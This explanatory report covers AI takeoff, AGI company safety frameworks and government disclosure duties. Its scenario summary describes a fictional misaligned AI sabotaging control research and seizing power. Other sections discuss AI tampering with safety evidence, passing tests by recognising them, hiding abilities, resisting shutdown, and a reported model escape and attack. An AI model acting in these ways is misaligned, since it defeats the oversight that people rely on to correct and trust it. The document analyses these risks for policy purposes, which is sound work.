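# Government preparation for AI takeoff: what planning and transparency obligations on AGI companies are meant to achieve

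## What is an AI takeoff, and why might a government prepare for one?

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise very quickly, mainly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Until recently people did nearly all of that research, and skilled researchers are scarce and slow to train. A company whose AI could do their work could add researchers by running more copies of a program, and any improvement to the program would reach all the copies at once. A government might prepare for a takeoff because a technology with large military and economic uses could change greatly in the time it normally takes to pass a law.

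Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. An AGI company is one likely to be among the first to build it, and the usual American examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, often uses the term on its blog.

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the coding, experiments and planning that go into making new AI systems. An AI that fixes a researcher's bugs automates a little of this work, and one that decides what to study next automates far more. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Some writers use the phrase only for full automation. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* defines it as a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. The company added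 that AI had not reached this point and might never do so.

Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before or without releasing it. A takeoff would happen largely through internal deployment, since the models doing the research would be used inside the company and would not have to become products.

### The feedback loop

AI research is a cycle. A researcher has an idea for a better training method, writes the code to try it, runs an experiment on a large number of chips, and uses the result to decide what to try next. The ideas that work go into the next model. The cycle starts to speed itself up when a company trains a model good enough to take over some of these steps and runs many copies of it in its own research department. The next model then arrives sooner, replaces the old one in the research department, and does the work better, which speeds up the development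 of the model after it.

Whether this amounts to a takeoff depends on how long each round takes compared with the last. Take research efficiency to be the amount of research a company gets done in a month, and suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the second takes 8.4 months and the third about 5.9. The whole endless series adds up to a finite time:

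12 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the total time has no limit and progress slows, even though AI is helping throughout.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Months for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 12 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 33 |
| The same | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 |
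| 1.2 times | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 89 |

The time it takes to double research speed is the work required divided by the current speed, which is twice as high after each doubling. If the next doubling requires 1.4 times as much work as the last, because the easy improvements are gone, it takes 1.4 / 2 = 0.7 times as long. If it requires 2.4 times as much, it takes 1.2 times as long. So whether progress accelerates depends on whether each doubling of research speed requires more than twice as much work as the last.

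The doublings would eventually stop because chips and physics set limits, but a ratio below one needs to hold for only a few rounds to produce a large jump. In the top row of the table, research runs 32 times faster after 33 months. The three rows are identical for the first year. An observer could tell them apart only by when the second doubling came, which in the fast case is around month 20, halfway through the 40 months. Real data are much noisier, so the cases would be even harder to distinguish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

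### What could break the loop

Computing power is the constraint that researchers discuss most. New ideas need testing, and tests need chips, which extra AI labour cannot supply. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45. If the number of chips stays fixed, ten times as much labour gives only about 3.5 times as much progress. The exponents are rough guesses, and estimates of the same relationship differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that workers would have to be about five times faster for overall AI progress to double, and mentions that the AI Futures Project's model gives a figure of about eight times. Anthropic's own estimate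 of the required gain was much higher, at roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing.

Experiments also take time. Thinking faster doesn't shorten a three-month training run, and the value of some ideas becomes clear only in large runs. A company can respond by running smaller experiments and choosing them better. This makes it more valuable to have what people in the field call research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argued in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that a fast takeoff would probably come from AI improving at research taste, and that almost no public research had measured how quickly it improves at this.

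Ideas may also get harder to find, which the worked example represents with the 1.4 or the 2.4. AI companies have so far more than made up for this, partly by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Lifland expects growth in both to slow considerably in the 2030s, so a loop that has not started by then would get less help from added staff and chips.

Even with these constraints, outcomes could differ widely. The policy writer Dean Ball described the range in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. At the mild end, noticeably better models arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. At the extreme end, automated research leads within a few months to a couple of years to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task. Ball thought both were possible but something in between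 was most likely, and he considered the uncertainty itself the most important fact for policymakers.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

People in this debate often picture a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress (progress from better methods rather than more chips) 50 percent faster than it would be without AI. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps this model in-house, citing its dangers, though the company also wants it for research. About 200 employees, 50 government officials and a number of Chinese spies know what it can do. OpenBrain briefs the White House and the Pentagon in February, and China steals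 the model soon afterwards.

In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-3 writes code better than any human by March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Overall progress is only about twice as fast, because the scenario attributes roughly half of past progress to additional computing power. By May, the President has seen an early version of Agent-3, while the public does not yet have Agent-2.

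The feedback loop then speeds up, and OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Its researchers find signs that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It seems to be sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control. An employee quits and leaks the evidence to the New York Times. With China a few months behind, a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to continue.

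AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, the AI aligns its successors to its own goals, and by 2030 it controls nearly everything and kills almost all of humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and moves to a safer design, which works. Lifland admitted in the AXRP interview that the people in this ending could not be confident the design would work. The team tried to write a version with a longer, safer delay but could not make the politics believable.

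Kokotajlo and colleagues presented the story as a prediction, not a recommendation. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. They also say that many of the details are guesses. The story is useful in this debate more for its sequence of events than for its dates. Research speeds up inside a company, the company keeps its best models internal, and a few people have to make a very large decision in a hurry.

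The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have since moved later, then earlier. By early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028 to 2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

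The largest revision came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, and they now put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of their own scenario. Their main evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The forecast deserves some caution because Lifland and colleagues published it quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Tadepalli also credits AI with less than half of the acceleration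 once growth in computing power is counted, and other forecasters still expect such AI to arrive much later.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The most detailed public figures on AI's role in AI research come from Anthropic. The company said that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the share had been under 1 percent in February, that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and that it did none of the work entirely on its own. Claude itself did the grading. In June, Anthropic had said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems, according to Scientific American, though the amount of code is a poor measure of research.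 OpenAI has said that its coding model Codex helped debug the training run of a later version of itself. AI was still mainly an assistant in the most important parts of the work. According to Globaia's summary of the METR assessment, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life".

### Two gaps

A company in OpenBrain's position might have no plan for the decisions it would face. In the central example from the AI Futures blog, a company might have a few weeks to decide whether to hand its chips to a research system that outperforms its own staff and that they do not understand. If the system is misaligned, it could sabotage the training of its far more capable successor. If it is safe, holding it back could waste a lead over China and delay safety research that the system might have done. The evidence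 about whether it is safe would probably be ambiguous. A company that had not already settled what evidence it needs and who decides would have to do so in those same weeks, with rivals close behind and a great deal of money at stake. Legal duties to plan are meant to get companies to settle these questions earlier.

Officials may not know that anyone is making such a decision. The AI Futures Project expects companies to release less of their best work and use more of it internally as models become more useful for research, because chips that serve customers can't be used to run that research. The public, and any government that relied on public releases, would then have an increasingly outdated picture of what AI can do. In the blog's worst case, the President learns of a superhuman research system in a midnight phone call from a company that already has one and needs help. In *AI 2027*,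 officials hear earlier, but only because OpenBrain wants to stay on good terms with the White House. CSET found that real evidence about automated AI research also depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Anthropic, for example, could have chosen not to publish its 26 percent figure. Disclosure duties are meant to make officials' knowledge depend less on such choices.

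## What would it mean for an AGI company to be prepared?

An AGI company is prepared for a takeoff if it has decided in advance which dangers to look for, what evidence would show they have arrived, how it will respond and who will decide. The leading companies record such decisions in a frontier safety framework, a written plan that covers dangerous capabilities, the tests for them and the response if they appear.

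### The case for planning early

The AI Futures Project argued for early planning in a 2025 post on the European Union's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with European AI law. The project preferred that companies and governments stop racing toward superintelligence, and supported planning and transparency as a fallback.

The AI Futures blog argues that a company should plan early because it may have only a few weeks to make decisions during a takeoff. Revising an early plan as it learns more is easier than writing one from scratch in that time.

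A company that plans early also plans before it knows whom the rules will favour. The AI Futures Project calls this a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. A company that can't yet tell whether it will be ahead or behind has less reason to skew the rules in its own favour. Once it has the leading model and its valuation is rising fast, its executives and shareholders have a strong financial reason not to pause.

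Early planning also lets more people take part. With a year to spare, a company can show its plan to independent experts, and Congress and the public can debate how much risk is acceptable. In the final weeks, a few executives and officials may have to decide that by themselves. By then, the company's security against spies may also be so tight that its engineers can't discuss the safety plan with anyone outside.

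Some precautions take years to build. CSET makes this point about protecting a model against state hackers, which is especially hard while many untrusted users have access to the model. A company that starts this work only when it needs the protection will be too late, however good its judgement.

### The parts of a plan

A plan begins with threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes one that matters especially in a takeoff, in which staff come to rely on an AI system inside the company and the system uses its access to change how the company trains later systems, or to tamper with evidence about their safety. Anthropic also treats very fast AI research as a danger in itself, because it could lead to all the other threats, such as help with biological weapons, in quick succession.

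A company uses its threat models to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which specified precautions are required. Google DeepMind works out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause a given harm and calls this a Critical Capability Level. Because models improve between tests, it also sets a lower alert threshold. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the alert is supposed to go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company then has to examine the model more closely and plan a response. If progress speeds up, models will improve more between tests held at fixed intervals, and the company can respond by testing more often or moving the alert threshold.

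The hardest part of the plan to write is probably the part specifying what evidence of alignment the company would need before letting a model take over research. Companies usually present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. An early safety case can rest on the model's inability to sabotage anything unnoticed. As models improve, the company instead has to show that its monitoring would catch sabotage or that the model has no tendency to attempt it. By the time AI does most of the research, it may also be producing much of the evidence for its own safety case, and it may be able to falsify that evidence. Anthropic therefore recommends very high standards of proof at that stage. A company can check its methods by deliberately training a misaligned model and seeing whether its tests detect the misalignment.

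Security goals specify which attackers a company intends to keep out. Companies often refer to a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 3 roughly means protection against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for any company whose AI can automate research. That level is strong enough to stop teams backed by leading states. Anthropic also recommends controls on the company's insiders, including the chief executive.

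A rule for pausing has to specify what would make the company stop and what would let it resume. Anthropic's rule depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model past its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it promises to match those measures, and to delay until it can. Neither promise applies in a close race against competitors whose safety measures are poor or unknown, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

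The plan also has to specify who makes decisions. At a minimum, the AI Futures Project wants a safety officer whom the company must consult before a risky deployment. It would prefer three lines of defence, an arrangement common in banks. The teams that run a product manage its risks day to day, a separate risk department sets limits and challenges those teams, and internal auditors who report to the board check both.

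Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive jointly approve its risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its public mission, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create much of the risk anyway. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock-market filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence but can only make recommendations to the leadership, as OpenAI explained when it revised its framework in 2025.

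### What a prepared test is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what a company gains by preparing. Suppose a new research model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and deploying a misaligned model causes a loss of 1,000 units. Delaying long enough to find out whether the model is misaligned causes a loss of 60, because the company gives up some of its lead and some useful research. The expected loss is then 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 from deploying at once and 60 from always delaying.

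Now suppose the company has prepared a test that catches 80 percent of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones. The company delays deployment if the test flags the model and deploys otherwise.

| Model | Test result | Probability | Cost | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Flagged, so the company delays | 0.08 | 60 | 4.8 |
| Misaligned | Missed, so the company deploys | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20.0 |
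| Good | Flagged, so the company delays | 0.09 | 60 | 5.4 |
| Good | Passed, so the company deploys | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | | **30.2** |

The test reduces the expected loss to about 30, half that of always delaying. Two thirds of that loss comes from misaligned models the test misses, so the result depends heavily on the catch rate. If the test caught only 40 percent of misaligned models, the expected loss would be about 68. Below a catch rate of about 48 percent, the company would do better to ignore the test and always delay. A model that could recognise a test and behave well during it might push the catch rate below that point without the company knowing. Preparation therefore includes checking the test, which is hard to do in a few weeks. The example also assumes that a delay settles whether the model is misaligned, which a real delay might not.

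### Voluntary plans since 2023

Companies started with general promises. In the White House commitments of 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft agreed to work toward sharing information about new capabilities and risks with the US government. That September, Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. The company promised not to train or deploy a model beyond a dangerous threshold without the matching safeguards. It also promised to define each new set of thresholds before its models crossed the previous one, so that there would always be a plan for the next step.

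OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It later said it did this well before its models came close to the capabilities the framework covered, so that it could plan its response in advance. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, when it described the risks as still "beyond the reach" of existing models (Google DeepMind, 2024). At a summit in Seoul that year, leading AI companies promised to manage severe risks, hold themselves accountable and be open with outsiders, including governments. But Elon Musk's xAI published no official policy until 2025, and most leading Chinese developers still had none when the AI Futures Project wrote its post that year.

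Anthropic is the easiest company to check because it publishes a log of changes to its policy. In October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint leads to further testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, but no longer automatically requires those safeguards. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the next thresholds in advance. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

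The largest change came in February 2026 with Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced this with a list of things Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remained, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

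This history partly supports the claim that early plans are more public-spirited. Anthropic made its toughest promise when no model was near the thresholds and keeping it required almost no sacrifice, and withdrew it when competition threatened to change that. But this also counts against relying on early plans, since a company that makes a generous promise because it is easy to keep may drop it once it becomes hard. The veil of ignorance was also fairly thin. In 2023 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already knew that they were among the leaders, even if they didn't know which of them would win.

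Anthropic's early plan was stricter about when to stop, but some of the later changes corrected mistakes and reflected a better understanding of how to test. Anthropic decided that the level of autonomy in its original threshold didn't justify the precautions attached to it, and that assessments every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The newer versions also require more disclosure. Anthropic now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report.

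OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. It dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, kept "High" and "Critical", and began studying whether models could hide their abilities or resist shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have passed its own red line for hacking ability. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High, and its own staff had to judge whether Critical applied.

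In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in a new model, Astra. It confirmed the rating, its first at that level, on September 1 in *Path to Astra* and said that the model required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring added as a safeguard used about 20 percent more computing power. OpenAI's safety framework had led it to take this precaution despite the extra computing, but the company was already rewriting the framework.

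### Plans for automated research

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Google judges how close its models are to this threshold partly by how much AI is speeding up its own work, since it doubts that any outsider would try harder to automate AI research than Google does. If a model reaches the critical level, Google must have safeguards, backed by a safety case, before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk use internally, but it can keep developing the model without them. It can also count its security as adequate if it matches other companies' security for comparable models, so weak security across the industry would lower the standard Google has to meet.

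Google's full assessments are due before a model's first external deployment, but in a takeoff that might come long after the company starts using the model internally, or never. Google also runs other checks during development, and its rule on high-risk internal use helps, but the company decides which uses are high-risk. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April 2026 version an improvement, mainly because it added lower capability levels that call for earlier attention, but the review found the new governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgement.

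Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model rated High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the model's risks. A model rated Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated none of its new models High for self-improvement. Four months later, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

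One of OpenAI's tests for the next level, Critical, is whether AI has made a new generation of models arrive five times faster for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before this test is met. It adds that OpenAI never defined "generation" precisely enough to measure, and that OpenAI had used outside evaluators for every tracked risk in an earlier model except self-improvement. The critique proposes instead that companies halt when an independent body finds that AI can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months. That would be easier to check, though success on test tasks is only indirect evidence of faster research.

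Independent grades for these plans are low. SaferAI, a group that rates company frameworks, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the February rewrite and classed the policy as "weak", according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*. Such grades measure what a company has promised, and it may do better or worse than that. Reviews of risk reports come closer to testing a company's conduct. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

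### Anthropic's threshold of November 2026

Anthropic's automated-research threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

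Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the combined gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling the productivity of researchers, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

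Anthropic clarified the wording of this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, to exclude the case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays steady. In the change log, the company said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic made the declaration in a series of financial documents. On October 26, 2026, it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with the two amended versions that followed. In the original, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened,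 and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

On November 5, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The next day, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. On November 10, it amended the filing again and declared the threshold met. It said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

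The system card and the filing can both be right, because the system card describes a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. It is also reasonable to let expectations count. Benchmarks reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for firm measurements would always act late. But outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen, and Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

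Reaching the threshold triggers a list of planned measures. Anthropic gives target dates for most of them in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it last updated three weeks before the declaration.

| Planned measure | Status by November 10, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ambitious research on security | Prototypes built, but the work on isolated systems largely left out physical security |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | Due January 1, 2027 |
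| Systematic assessments of the models' alignment | Assessments continuing, but the roadmap goal retired in October |
| Internal attack tests that outperform the company's bounty programme | Completed early |
| Risk reports with review by an outside expert | Reports under way; METR had reviewed the August section on automated research |

Anthropic had made progress on part of this list. In its attack tests, an automated system looked for ways around the safeguards on biological weapons. It matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, whereas the bounty programme had taken weeks or months. Anthropic made less progress on its alignment goal. In *Previous goals*, an archive of its former targets, the company admits that it had challenged its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training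 data against its published principles, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

Anthropic had expected to finish most of its goals by early 2027, when it thought fully automated or dramatically faster research might become plausible. Although the company had planned for this moment for years, important work was still unfinished when the declaration came, about seven weeks before the deadline for "eyes on everything" and nearly eight months before the deadline for a broad upgrade of ordinary security.

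Reaching the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to slow down. Its two promises to delay also apply only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk. The policy does require outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model past the threshold. It is unclear whether the declaration triggers that rule, since Anthropic based the declaration on models that don't exist yet. Anthropic said afterward that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

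### Why some want these duties in law

A company might ignore a good plan because most of the harm from a misaligned model would fall on other people, while the company would bear most of the loss from a delay. Using the invented numbers from the earlier example, suppose the company counts only a tenth of the harm, 100 units instead of 1,000, but still counts the delay as 60. Its expected loss is then 10 if it deploys at once and about 12 if it follows its own test. It would deploy even a model that the test flagged. Such a model has a 47 percent chance of being misaligned (0.08 / 0.17), so the expected loss from deploying it is 47, compared with 60 from waiting.

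Competition makes the temptation stronger, because a company that delays loses more when a rival is close behind. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*). Yet as Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, and that any slowdown had to cover the whole industry. Google similarly notes in its framework that some precautions protect society only if all the relevant companies take them. CSET expects competition to pressure companies to release models that cross their own risk thresholds, on the grounds that someone else will release similar ones anyway.

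Enforcement is also weak under a voluntary framework, because the company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules. The AI Futures Project doubts that a company would pause a lucrative deployment because of a promise in an obscure PDF from five years earlier. A law could require every leading company to have a plan and penalise those that broke it, which would reduce the disadvantage of being careful. Anthropic says in its policy that having third parties oversee all the leading developers is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for measures ranging from transparency rules to government power to block dangerous deployments.

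CSET favours a lighter approach for the near term, in which the government shares security expertise and helps companies agree on best practices, with legislation if they don't disclose important information voluntarily. That would be quicker to arrange and would avoid fixing immature methods in law, but companies could abandon a plan when it became expensive.

A legal duty would not guarantee a good plan. The AI Futures Project supports such duties but expects regulators to have difficulty telling from outside whether a company's safety officer is really independent and has the right incentives. An official can easily confirm that a company has a safety officer, but it is much harder to find out whether that officer could stop a deployment.

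## What could a government do with early sight of a takeoff?

Supporters of disclosure duties want officials to learn about a company's capabilities, security and plans while development is under way, because most useful government responses to a takeoff take months or years to prepare. If a President first hears of a superhuman research system in a midnight phone call, as in the AI Futures Project's worst case, the President could do little except approve the company's proposal or order it to stop. The President's advisers would also have to rely on the company's account of the danger, since nobody in government would have studied the system.

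### What officials could prepare

Officials get better at judging AI models by studying them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that agencies that collect information early learn how to analyse it and keep it secure, while those that start in an emergency will make worse decisions and put companies' secrets at greater risk. Studying one company's best model also shows what other people will soon be able to do. Once a leading model can do something, cheaper, foreign or freely downloadable models can do it soon afterwards, as *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* points out (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025, for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank).

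Visibility could also help legislators write rules that bind every company at once. Without good information, they may choose the wrong definition of which models the rules cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, and the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that legislators should let an agency update such definitions. The agency could do this sensibly only if it knew what companies were building.

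An agreement with China to slow a takeoff would require even more preparation, because each government would want proof that the other wasn't secretly training more powerful models. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a 2025 guest post on the AI Futures blog, warns that such proof gets harder to obtain as the number of chips in the world grows and China makes more of its own. American officials would also need to know what American companies can do before deciding which limits to propose.

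Officials who know which company is furthest ahead, and how well it protects its models, can send help where it matters most. The government has decades of experience with security clearances and classified information, and its intelligence agencies may know what foreign spies are after. It could also direct alignment researchers to a company whose safety team was too small. Marsh sees a drawback in very strong security. Poor security works a little like transparency because it lets outsiders learn what a company is doing, so a data centre that keeps out foreign states could also make a secret takeoff more likely. This is a reason to arrange the government's access before the company tightens its security.

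An early warning also gives officials time to prepare for an emergency, often without intervening in the AI company. They can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure if a new model makes cyberattacks easier, or expand biodefence if it makes biological weapons easier to build. They can also decide who in government needs to hear about a danger. Egan and colleagues recall that an independent commission found the US government already had the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks of September 11, 2001, but that it was scattered across agencies that didn't share it. A company's report to a single AI office could likewise fail to reach the other agencies that need it.

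### How much warning is enough?

An example with invented numbers shows how visibility and speed interact. Suppose that, at the normal pace of progress, a warning sign appears in a company's models 12 months before a danger arrives. The government needs 9 months to respond, and the company releases each model 4 months after building it. Officials have enough time if they hear about the warning sign at once, but if they find out only when the company releases the model, they have 8 months left, which is one month too few.

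If progress is twice as fast, the 12 months shrink to 6, but the company still takes 4 months to release a model. The government then has 6 months if it hears immediately and 2 if it waits for the release, and neither is enough.

| Speed of progress | When officials find out | Warning time | Enough for a 9-month response? | Enough for a 5-month response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | At once | 12 months | Yes | Yes |
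| Normal | At release | 8 months | No | Yes |
| Doubled | At once | 6 months | No | Yes |
| Doubled | At release | 2 months | No | No |

The last column shows what would happen if the government had prepared well enough to respond in 5 months. At normal speed, either early notice or a quick response is sufficient. At double speed the government needs both, so early notice helps only if the government has already built the capacity to respond quickly. With a 9-month response, early notice stops being enough once progress runs more than a third faster than normal, because 12 months of notice then shrinks to less than 9 (12 / 1.33 ≈ 9).

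The speed of progress could also change after the warning. If progress continues at its normal speed for 3 months and then doubles in speed, the remaining 9 months of progress take only 4.5, and the government has 7.5 months in total. Officials who had planned on 12 months would be late even though they were warned immediately. The 4-month release delay may also be optimistic, since officials who relied on releases would get no warning from a model that the company never released.

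Nine months is fast for some government actions and slow for others, as figures from Egan and colleagues show.

| Action | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Typical federal regulation, from proposal to final implementation | 2 to 3 years |
| CHIPS Act (subsidies for chip manufacturing), passage through Congress | More than a year |
| Trump administration's AI Action Plan, from the President's order to delivery | 180 days |
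| CARES Act (pandemic relief), from first negotiations to signature | Just over a week |
| 2024 order to federal civilian agencies to disconnect a vulnerable network product | 2 days |

The quickest actions used powers and procedures that already existed. The two-day order, for example, relied on authority that Congress had granted ten years earlier. That authority covered only federal civilian agencies, so officials could not have used it to direct an AI company. A new regulation to deal with a takeoff would probably take much longer than 9 months. During the 180 days it took to produce the AI Action Plan, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled.

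### Building capacity first

The legal researchers Winter and Bullock want the government to build its capacity now and leave most decisions about regulation until later. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, and that nobody can predict its risks and benefits well. They also assume that a technology with such large military uses will eventually need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. If they are right, a government that waits for clear evidence will start building those institutions too late, but detailed rules written today will probably be bad. As an example of such rules, they cite a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once.

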